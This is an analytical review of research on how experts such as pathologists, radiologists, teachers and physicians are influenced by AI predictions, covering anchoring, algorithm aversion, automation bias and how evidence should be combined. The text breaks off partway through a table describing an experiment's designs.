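Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the displayed number, move in the direction that seems right, and stop too soon. In a common version of the theory, they stop at the first value that seems plausible. For example, a pathologist might think that between 20% and 40% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. If her screen shows 60%, she would come down to 40%, and if it shows 10%, she would go up to 20%. A trainee who finds anything from 10% to 70% plausible would stay at the displayed number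 in both cases. The number should therefore bias experts less the more precisely they can judge a case on their own. Experts should also stay closer to the number when they are hurried or distracted, because adjusting takes effort.

The other explanation is selective recall. To decide whether 60% could be right, the pathologist looks for signs that it is. She notices the dense clusters of tumour cells and pays less attention to the inflammatory cells between them, so her estimate rests on one-sided evidence. Expertise could reduce or increase this effect, because an expert knows more reasons to doubt a wrong number but can also find more support for it. Extra time would help only if she spent it looking for evidence against the number.

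Both processes could operate at once. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect of the wheel, which counts against the first explanation if the only problem was a lack of effort. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on AI-assisted predictions of students' performance, in which time limits made people stay closer to the AI's value. It also cites an experiment on consumer prices, in which time pressure made no significant difference.

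### What weight of advice can and cannot show

Weight of advice, the usual measure of a number's pull, has this formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and revises her estimate to 50 has given the advice a weight of (50 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 0.5. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice and above 1 if she overshoots it.

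The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and unstable when the two are close. Someone who goes from 58 to 55 after advice of 60 gets a weight of −1.5 for a change of three points. Many researchers therefore count values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1. Another version divides the size of the change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the advice. The result is always between 0 and 1, but it ignores direction. With a first estimate of 40 and advice of 60, a final answer of 30 scores 10/(10 + 30) = 0.25, which suggests moderate reliance on the advice even though the person moved away from it.

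A bigger problem is that the right weight depends on who is more accurate. If the expert's errors and the model's are independent and average zero, the weight that minimises the average squared error is

E² / (E² + M²)

where E and M are the standard deviations of the expert's and the model's errors. When the two are equally accurate, this is 0.5. If the expert's errors have a standard deviation of 12 points and the model's 6, it is 144/180 = 0.8, and if the figures are the other way round, it is 0.2. An expert with a weight of 0.5 has therefore moved too little in the first of these unequal cases and too far in the second. Only in the second case might she be anchored on the model's number.

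People who receive advice from another person usually adjust their estimates too little towards it. According to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), they typically move 30–35% of the way, although they would be more accurate if they moved about halfway towards a randomly chosen adviser's estimate. This seems to contradict the research on anchoring, where people move too far. One likely reason is that people in advice experiments, unlike those who watched the wheel, have already written down an estimate of their own, which may itself act as an anchor.

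Researchers can measure how much of an expert's movement towards a displayed number is anchoring only if they know how much weight the number deserves. They can use a number that carries no information and so deserves no weight. The experts must know this, because a doctor who believes that a random number came from a good model is being sensible when she moves towards it. Researchers can also tell experts how accurate the advice is and calculate how far each should move from their first estimate. If they instead give two groups the same advice under different labels, the difference between the groups measures the effect of the label but does not show which group was closer to the right weight.

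### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues tested how a real model's predictions influenced the estimates of 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of breast or bowel cancer tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. Two weeks later, participants estimated the same images again with the model's prediction on screen, along with its cell detections and some example images to explain the prediction. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

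The model, an object detector, counted tumour cells and other cells. The researchers trained it on one public set of breast cancer images and deliberately tested it on images from other sources as well. It was highly accurate on about half of the 20 images and made substantial errors on the rest, so participants saw realistic mistakes.

The model reduced the average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the model misled participants about whether a sample exceeded the 25% of tumour cells required for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, a participant was first on the correct side of this threshold but ended up on the wrong side with the model. The opposite happened 29 times. So although the model made estimates more accurate on average, when participants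 crossed the threshold to agree with it, they were wrong slightly more often than right.

The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including many in which the model was right or the participant had been wrong from the start. The rate must have been higher among cases where the participant's first answer was correct and the model's prediction was wrong.

Rosbach and colleagues estimated the overall pull with a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that allows each participant to have a different baseline. It predicted the aided estimate from the participant's first estimate (coefficient 0.55) and the AI's prediction (coefficient 0.44). For a given first estimate, the aided estimate was on average 4.4 points higher when the AI's prediction was ten points higher. They describe this as a moderate anchoring effect.

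That conclusion is stronger than the design allows, because nobody repeated the task without the model. Suppose a pathologist read each image twice unaided, making a new random error each time, and the model's errors were independent of hers and about as large. Her first reading and the model's prediction would be equally good predictors of the true percentage, and so of her second reading. The regression would give each a coefficient close to 0.5, even though she never saw the prediction. In practice, people probably repeat some of their errors on the same image, which would lower the model's coefficient, but without a control group we can't tell by how much.

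The same problem affects the comparison of good and bad advice. The model's coefficient was 0.74 when its prediction was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues conclude from the second figure that participants could not fully disregard poor advice. But under the assumptions of the previous paragraph, two unaided readings would produce coefficients of about 0.8 and 0.2. The model very likely influenced these participants, since their average error fell, although practice may have helped too. It is unclear how strongly the model influenced them and how much of that influence was anchoring.

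Time pressure did not change how often the model led people across the threshold to a wrong answer, which happened in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. The average error in those cases was larger under time pressure (27.8 points against 19.4), but with only 19 widely scattered cases in each condition, this could easily be chance. The pull of the prediction also seemed stronger under time pressure, with a coefficient of 0.48 against 0.41. Insufficient adjustment could explain this increase, but participants also had good reason to give the model more weight, because their unaided estimates were worse when they had to hurry.

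More experienced participants relied on the model less. On the 0-to-1 version of weight of advice, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, or by 0.18 between people with less than five years and people with more than fifteen. Only two participants had less than five years of experience. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that lower reliance protects experts from bad predictions but also means they benefit less from good ones. Reliance was also higher when participants felt more confident in their aided estimate. They rated their confidence after seeing the prediction, so agreeing with the model may have made them confident rather than the reverse.

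### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

An expert's response to a number may also depend on where they think it came from, though findings from two well-known lines of research seem to conflict. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical algorithm's forecasts and a human's. People who had seen the algorithm perform were less willing to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human. They also lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

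Logg and colleagues found the opposite preference in people who had not seen the adviser make any errors. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, all received the same advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and guessed again. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for people who thought the number came from an algorithm and 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. The "algorithm" was an average of earlier participants' guesses. The pattern also held for forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and of romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers on average expected people to prefer human advice.

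The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier experiments who had not seen the algorithm perform either preferred it or were indifferent. *Algorithm Aversion* reports how people react to mistakes they see an algorithm make, though other authors have often cited it as proof of a general dislike of algorithms.

People can also prefer an algorithm's advice and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from one randomly chosen person and others that it came from an algorithm averaging 314 people's estimates. The right weight was about 0.5 for the single person and close to 1 for the algorithm. Participants gave the person a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, so they underweighted both, and the algorithm by more.

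Most of these participants were not experts. When Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in US national security, the professionals gave little weight to advice, whatever its label. With advice from an algorithm, they forecast political and business events less accurately than the online participants did. Two experiments published in 2026 complicate the inference that experts resist advice in general.

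### Teachers and a wrong mark

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The researchers randomised whether the suggested mark appeared to come from a colleague or from an algorithmic grading system. The grading system did not exist, but the researchers had checked with ChatGPT-4o that an AI might make errors of this kind.

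Teachers could work out the fair mark from the list, so the right weight for the suggestion was zero. In the harsh version, their marks were still off by an average of 1.4 points when the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 when it was labelled as an algorithm's. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics and location, the difference was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the error under the human label. In the lenient version, the average errors were 1.9 points with the human label and 1.8 with the algorithm label. That difference was not significant, but its confidence interval of −0.63 to 0.41 does not rule out an effect as large as the one in the harsh version. A combined analysis did find that the label's effect differed between the two versions.

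No group graded the work without a suggestion, so the size of the pull towards the suggested 5 is uncertain. Average errors of 1.4 to 1.9 points look like a strong pull, since the suggestion was always three points from the fair mark, but some teachers might have given a weak student more than 2 anyway, for effort. The evidence for the label's effect is stronger, because the two groups differed only in what they believed about the source of the suggestion.

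Goulas and colleagues attribute the result for harsh marks mainly to teachers' belief that the algorithm was competent. But teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's in both versions, which makes this explanation doubtful. They gave these ratings after choosing a mark and may have adjusted them to justify it. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but the differences between subgroups were uncertain.

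### Doctors and a signal of known accuracy

*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), a discussion paper that has not been peer-reviewed, reports an experiment in which the right answer can be calculated. In late 2025, 372 Danish primary care physicians read descriptions of six patients who might have a urinary tract infection. They estimated the probability of infection, received a positive or negative result, and estimated the probability again. For about half of them, the result came from a dipstick, a cheap urine test they use routinely. For the others, it came from a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's medical records and current dipstick result.

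All physicians learned that their signal detected 80% of infections and came back negative for 60% of patients without one. A positive result is 0.8/0.4 = 2 times as common in infected patients as in others, and a negative result is 0.2/0.6 = one third as common. A doctor who initially puts the chance of infection at 50% should raise it to 67% after a positive result and lower it to 25% after a negative one, whether the result comes from the dipstick or the AI.

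Physicians moved their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result, but by 7.6 points (41%) less after an AI result. The table uses Huang and colleagues' regression results to show where a typical physician who started at 50% would have finished.

| Result | Correct probability | After the dipstick | After the AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
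| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

The physicians whose estimates moved furthest were thus close to the correct answer. Physicians used the dipstick almost perfectly and gave the AI too little weight, especially when it indicated no infection. A researcher who measured only how far the estimates moved might have wrongly concluded that the dipstick was the stronger anchor.

The average combines two problems. About a third of the physicians in the AI group (34%) hardly responded to the tool, changing their estimate by less than three points for at least four of the six patients. Only 7% responded so little to the dipstick. The physicians who did use the AI responded to its positive results as strongly as others did to a positive dipstick, but gave too little weight to its negative results. Huang and colleagues suggest that training explains this. Danish doctors learn that a negative result on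 this dipstick is good evidence against infection, but they have no such rule for a new AI tool. Physicians who had intended to prescribe antibiotics were also 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

Some physicians may not have believed the stated accuracy. Huang and colleagues found much the same effect among physicians who had previously rated the dipstick as less accurate than the figures in the experiment, and physicians changed their estimates more when the stated accuracy was higher. But a doctor can accept such figures for a test she has used for years and still doubt them for a program she has never seen. If so, her caution was reasonable, and the "correct" answers in the table require too large a change. Physicians who ignored the tool often mentioned a lack of trust or transparency, while those who used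 it were more likely to mention that it drew on more data than they had.

What the algorithm was compared with probably matters more here than a general resistance to outside information or a reaction to mistakes. The physicians used the dipstick well, whereas the national security professionals seemed to resist outside information in general. They also never found out whether the tool was right, so they were not reacting to its mistakes like the people in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. Logg and colleagues' participants preferred an algorithm to anonymous strangers, while the Danish physicians preferred a test they knew well to an algorithm they did not. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) cites earlier studies that fit this explanation, in which people gave experts' forecasts more weight than algorithms' forecasts. The explanation does not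 easily account for the Greek teachers, who gave a harsh mark more weight when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a colleague.

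## Automation bias: accepting wrong advice and missing what the system misses

The Greek teachers gave marks that were far from the fair mark, although they could have checked against the list of correct answers in front of them. In automation bias, people adopt a system's errors because they have not checked for themselves. This can happen when the system displays no number, and even when it gives no advice. A radiologist who searches a scan less carefully because the software has marked nothing may miss a tumour that she would have found on her own.

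### Commission and omission

In Skitka's flight simulation, students with a monitoring aid followed its wrong instructions (commission errors) and missed events that it failed to announce (omission errors). Students without the aid missed hardly any of the same events, so general inattention can't explain the omissions.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students who had the aid did worse than those without it only on the events the aid missed. On the 88 events where the aid was right, students who had it responded correctly to 83 on average, and the others to 72, according to Skitka's report to NASA. The paper's abstract states more generally that students without the aid outperformed those who had it.

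Breast imaging researchers use "commission" and "omission" differently from Skitka. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* defines a commission error as diagnosing a malignancy in a normal mammogram, and an omission error as missing one that is present. If an AI labels a cancer benign and the radiologist accepts the label, she makes an omission error by this definition but a commission error by Skitka's, because she followed wrong advice. Skitka's distinction is more informative about what went wrong, because a radiologist who reads a wrong label at least has a claim to check, whereas nothing prompts her to check an area the software left unmarked.

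### How checking lapses

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) traced both kinds of error largely to attention. When a system is usually right, an operator who keeps checking it and finding nothing wrong has less and less reason to think the next check will be worth the effort. They found that this happens mainly when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. The students in Skitka's study, for example, had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick throughout.

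The students relied on the aid even though they thought it was less reliable than it was. It announced 94% of events and gave the right instruction 94% of the time, but on average they estimated both figures at about 82%. Those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of at least 0.44. They answered the questionnaire after the task, so some of them may just have been describing what they had done. Still, the students seem to have treated monitoring as the aid's job.

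The operator's attention then shifts to the areas the system flags. Gommers and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center recorded radiologists' eye movements as they read mammograms. *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, from AuntMinnie, reports that with AI support they spent more time on the flagged areas and less on the rest of the breast. Their reading time hardly changed, at 30.8 seconds with AI and 29.4 without, but *Sharper Screening AI Boosts Radiologist Accuracy and Focus* notes that their eyes covered significantly less of the breast. They also detected cancer more accurately, according to RSNA. When the flags are good, looking less at unflagged areas leaves more attention for the places that need it, but it also puts patients whose cancer is elsewhere at greater risk of a missed diagnosis.

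Finally, the operator has to overlook the evidence that the system is wrong, or see it and give it too little weight. To find out which happens, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine a flight computer that reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. She told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were, and varied these figures and the risk across 18 versions of the scenario. Most students followed the more reliable source. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average choice was 0.01. Because students who could not overlook the gauges did not favour the computer, Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably followed wrong instructions because they had not looked at the gauges.

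Professional pilots' errors are harder to explain this way. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of a fire. Almost all of them shut down the engine, although they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A pilot who remembers an absent cue may not have looked for it, or he may have looked and seen what he expected. If he did look, a rule requiring him to check the other indicators would not have helped.

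### Wrong advice about mammograms and written cases

The best-known medical experiment on commission errors is reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

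The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The figures come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The last column combines the results for the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions.

| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | All 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
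| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

These large differences don't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because Dratsch and colleagues compared mammograms that had correct suggestions with different mammograms that had wrong ones. The radiologists would have misjudged some of the second set without any suggestion, and the AI probably helped them reach 80% on the first set.

A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the 40 mammograms (70%), which is better than the inexperienced and moderately experienced groups did. Those groups accepted many wrong suggestions, but they also chose a different category for about one in five of the right ones. Telling them to trust the AI less would not have fixed this, because they lacked the ability to tell when it was wrong.

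Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested advice from ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from 2024, in a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult the model's recommendations if they wished. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

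Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in graded the answers on both reasoning and diagnosis. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three altered cases, the participants scored about 28 points lower on those cases and got the leading diagnosis right about 37 points less often.

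The trial shows that the model's errors still influenced these physicians, even though they had taken a course on AI and were free to ignore the model. It does not show that they did worse with the faulty model than they would have with no model, because it had no third group without recommendations. The physicians with altered cases received wrong advice and also lacked the right advice that the others had, so either could explain the difference between the groups. Sánchez classes this kind of evidence as a "signal", his term for findings from single studies or from designs that are open to confounding or lack a necessary comparison.

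### Cancers that the software did not flag

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) did collect unaided readings of the same cases. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read them again with Lunit, a commercial AI product that scores suspicious areas out of 100. The software marked any area that scored at least 10. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the software got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. It found the cancer in 26 cases and correctly left 6 normal mammograms unmarked.

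For the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. All the readers did the round without the software first, so practice should, if anything, have helped them in the second round.

The false alarms had the opposite effect from those in Dratsch's experiment. Readers correctly cleared a median of 21% of these healthy women without the software and 39% with it. This may be because the software showed marks even when their scores were low. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the software displayed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall this woman for further tests when they read the image alone, but only two did once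 they saw the marks. A score of 35 out of 100 may have reassured them about a shadow that had worried them.

Another possibility is that the readers had become less willing to recall anyone by the second round. That would explain why they missed more cancers and also cleared more healthy women. This would have been easier to rule out if half the readers had started with the software.

The eye-tracking results fit the attention account, but the changes were small. On the cancers the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with it and 0.47 without it, a drop of about 6%. On false alarms, their average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with the software and 0.56 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers searched and paused less when the software had not marked the right area. A 6% drop seems too small to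 explain why they found almost half as many cancers, unless the missing fixations would have landed on the tumours. Some readers may have looked at a tumour and dismissed it because it had no mark.

It is also unclear how often such errors happen in real screening, where the software misses far fewer than 14 of 40 cancers. The best evidence is the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews. It randomised about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. If radiologists with AI were overlooking many cancers, more cancers in that group should have caused symptoms before the next screening. Such cancers occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it, and screening found cancer in 6.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without it. The trial therefore gives no sign that omission errors outweighed the benefits. They may still have occurred,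 because the extra cancers that AI helped to find could offset, in these totals, missed cancers that a radiologist would have caught alone.

### When outcomes contradict the system

An expert who relies too much on a system might rely on it less after seeing the results. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with a total of 223 people who said they were physicians. Each imagined treating 60 patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

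The patients' labels were unrelated to recovery in both experiments. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each kind of patient on a scale from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues define the correct answer as the difference between the two recovery rates, which is 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

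| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels in both experiments and still believed in them after 60 patients, partly because their own decisions affected the results they saw. With the working drug, they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of those patients recovered, compared with 48% of the others. Anyone who only noticed which group did better would have concluded that the AI was right. To discover the mistake, they had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other.

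Even that comparison would have been weak. A typical physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. If the true recovery rates were identical, the observed difference between groups of this size would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The physicians' ratings for the two labels differed by 18.5 points. A careful statistician who began with some trust in the AI could have ended up believing in a similar but smaller difference. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the system may have been sensible when the physicians knew nothing else about the disease.

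This defence works less well for the useless drug. The physicians could compare an average of about 34 treated and 26 untreated patients, enough to show that the drug did not raise recovery by anything like 50 points. However, in both experiments their ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. They may have thought they were being asked for that percentage, or they may have forgotten to consider how many patients would have recovered without the drug. People can make either mistake without an AI. An earlier experiment by the same group found similar results in members of the public, using instructions that did not emphasise that the labels came from an AI. The new experiments show that physicians can keep believing a wrong classification while evidence against it builds up, but they do not show that physicians would have doubted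 a colleague's classification sooner.

### Whether expertise protects

Findings on the effect of experience conflict, but some of the conflict disappears when commission and omission errors are considered separately. In the aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues, false alarms strongly influenced the residents but had no measurable effect on the specialists' ratings. In the study by Taib and colleagues, experienced readers also coped well with false alarms but missed many more cancers when the software had not marked them.

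This may be because a false alarm directs the expert to a particular spot, where she can use her knowledge to reject it. If the software misses something, her knowledge doesn't help until she looks in the right place. Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students, fits this idea. Students who had learned about both kinds of error beforehand made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they made just as many omission errors. None of these studies compared experts and novices on both kinds of error in the same task, so the explanation remains a guess.

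Experience did not fully protect Dratsch's radiologists against commission errors either. The very experienced group was right on fewer than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. These suggestions may have been harder to dismiss than a wrongly marked aneurysm because a BI-RADS category is an overall rating on which competent radiologists can differ by a step. When a system marks an aneurysm on an artery, a specialist can look at that spot and see a normal vessel.

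In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) had eight pathologists with varied experience diagnose 115 biopsy slides from the larynx, with and without a model the researchers had trained on 1,949 slides from one Paris hospital. The sessions were at least two weeks apart and in random order. When the model missed a cancer, the more dangerous errors came from two of the less experienced pathologists, who accepted its diagnosis of normal tissue or a mild abnormality. One specialist accepted its diagnosis of a severe abnormality, which is a less dangerous error because it still leads to treatment, and another rejected the model's mild diagnosis in favour of a severe one. These are individual cases and can't show how specialists in general would respond.

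Medical experts may also lack the skills needed to check an AI system. Most of the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study were not trained to test whether a classification works, and everyday practice encourages them to follow established protocols. Likewise, a radiologist who has read thousands of mammograms may have little experience of how a particular program fails. The readers in Taib and colleagues' study had limited experience with AI. More experience might teach them where the software is weak, or it might make them check even less. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warned that even experienced readers who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

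### When following wrong advice is rational

Researchers often count an expert as biased whenever she gives the same wrong answer as the system. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with radiology residents, explicitly defines bias this way. The definition includes residents who would have made the same mistake alone, as well as those who had good reason to follow advice that turned out to be wrong.

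Suppose an expert is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and a system in 95%, and their errors are conditionally independent. If each is equally accurate for both answers, 100 cases will on average look like this:

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 76 | 19 |
| System wrong | 4 | 1 |

The expert and the system disagree in 23 cases, and the system is right in 19 of these, or about 83%. If the expert cannot tell which disagreements the system gets wrong, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should always follow the system. Her accuracy then rises from 80% to 95% overall, but in the five cases where the system is wrong, it falls from 80% to zero because she gives up four correct answers. An experimenter who looked only at those five cases would find the worst possible automation bias, even though following the system was her best strategy.

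This result hardly depends on whether the errors are independent. Even if the expert were right in all five cases that the system got wrong, the system would still be right in 20 of their 25 disagreements. If she were wrong in all five, they would disagree in only 15 cases, and the system would be right in all of them. Her knowledge of the particular case does matter. She may be right 80% of the time overall but 99% sure about an obvious fracture. If her confidence is justified and the errors are independent, the odds are 0.99 × 0.05 to 0.01 × 0.95, or about five to one in her favour, and she should overrule the system. The break-even point is 95% confidence, which equals the system's own accuracy.

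In the pathology study, the amount of automation bias depends on how it is counted. When the eight pathologists could see the model's output, they missed invasive cancer in 35 of the 312 diagnoses they made on slides that contained it. The model had also missed the cancer in 19 of these 35 cases. By the residents' definition, all 19 could count as automation bias, but the pathologist had recognised the cancer without the model in only five of them. On the same slides, the pathologists missed about 54 cancers when they worked alone. The model may therefore have caused five misses, but it helped the pathologists avoid far more.

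The objection therefore undermines any claim of bias that rests only on how often experts follow wrong advice, but it does not excuse someone who follows advice despite plain evidence that it is wrong. Skitka's students knew that their gauges were always right, so once they had seen the gauges, no degree of trust in the aid justified following an instruction that contradicted them. The pilots who shut down an engine broke a rule that they endorsed in the questionnaire.

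Students without the aid had the same joystick task and missed only 3% of the six test events, so the joystick did not make the gauges too hard to watch. Even so, not looking for a contradiction can be rational if checking takes effort and rarely finds one. To judge whether the aided students checked too little, a researcher would also need to know how serious an error would be. Missing a few events in a simulation mattered little to undergraduates earning course credit, but missing an engine problem could be serious for an airline pilot.

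Experts also show bias if they follow doubtful advice as readily as good advice. The pathologists' model displayed a confidence score with each diagnosis, and the scores were low for all six slides on which it misled them about a cancer. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues report that the less experienced pathologists did not take these scores into account. Their reliance is harder to defend as rational, because the scores showed that these predictions were less certain than others.

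For omission errors, the most useful evidence would be a record of where the expert looked. The absence of a mark from a good program is real evidence that a mammogram is normal. If, for example, a program leaves 10% of cancers and 60% of healthy breasts unmarked, the absence of a mark should divide the odds of cancer by six. A radiologist who put the chance of cancer at 30% from the image alone should then lower it to about 7%. Whether she should still recall the woman depends on the harms of a missed cancer and of unnecessary tests. But this calculation assumes that she has examined the image. Suppose she recalled the woman when reading alone but not when using the software. If her eyes rested on the tumour in both sessions, she had weighed the absence of a mark against what she saw, correctly or not. If she never looked at the tumour when she had the software, she had relied on the absence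 of a mark instead of her own search.

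## How experts combine the prediction with what they already know

A radiologist who has examined a scan thoroughly can still make a mistake when she combines her own reading with a model's prediction, even if both are good. Suppose a chest X-ray leads her to put the odds of pneumonia at 3 to 1, or 75%. A model then analyzes the same image and gives a prediction that is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If the prediction is based only on the shadow she has already taken into account, it adds no information and she should stay at 75%. If she mistakenly treats it as separate evidence, she multiplies her odds by 3 and arrives at 9 to 1, or 90%.

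If the model had instead used evidence she had missed, 90% could be the right answer. The screen would look the same in both cases, so she can't tell from the prediction alone how much to change her own estimate. She also needs to know how much of the evidence behind the prediction she has already used.

### Two weights

Double-counting the X-ray is signal dependence neglect. An expert can also give the AI's evidence too much or too little weight, whether or not it overlaps with her own. Agarwal and colleagues separate these mistakes with a model of the odds an expert reports after seeing a prediction:

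log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log(odds from the expert's own evidence)

An expert who combines the evidence correctly has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that counts only what the prediction adds to her own reading. If *b* is smaller than *d*, an expert gives the AI too little weight relative to her own evidence, which is automation neglect. If *b* is larger than *d*, she gives it too much, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation bias.

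For example, a radiologist who starts at 20% and receives new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 should finish at 60%. With *d* = 1 and *b* = 0.5 she would finish at 38%, and with *b* = 1.5 at 79%. If both weights were 0.5, she would finish at 55%. She would be discounting both sources equally, so she would show neither automation neglect nor automation bias, but her answer would still be too close to 50%.

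In the model, an expert who ignores the overlap double-counts by using the likelihood ratio among all patients instead of the ratio among those who look the same to her. In the pneumonia example, the ratio among all patients is 3, but the correct ratio is 1.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that automation neglect cannot make decisions worse on its own, provided *d* is 1. An expert who underweights new evidence moves her estimate in the right direction but stops too soon. Suppose she treats patients whose probability of disease is above 50%. If her estimate starts at 40% and should rise to 60%, she might stop at 45% and fail to treat, but she would have made the same mistake without the AI. If her estimate does rise above 50%, the correct probability is also above 50%, so she is right to treat. An expert with automation bias can move her estimate too far and cross the threshold when the correct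 probability does not, so the AI can make her decision worse.

Ignoring the overlap can make decisions worse whatever the values of *b* and *d*, and can even lead the expert to adjust her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the model usually gives about 60% for scans that look to the radiologist like this one, but gives this one 40%. If only 15% of all patients have the disease, 40% is high for an average patient, so she raises her estimate. But it is low for a patient whose scan looks like this, so she should have lowered it.

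### The experiment

The 227 radiologists in the experiment always saw the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues randomised whether they also saw predictions from CheXpert, the 2019 image classifier, and whether they saw the clinical history, which made four conditions. Accuracy again means agreement with the panel of five chest specialists. The experiment used three designs because each has a different weakness.

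| Design | Radiologists | Cases | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 159 | 60 patients each, 15 in each condition, none seen twice | No radiologist judges the same patient with and without the AI |
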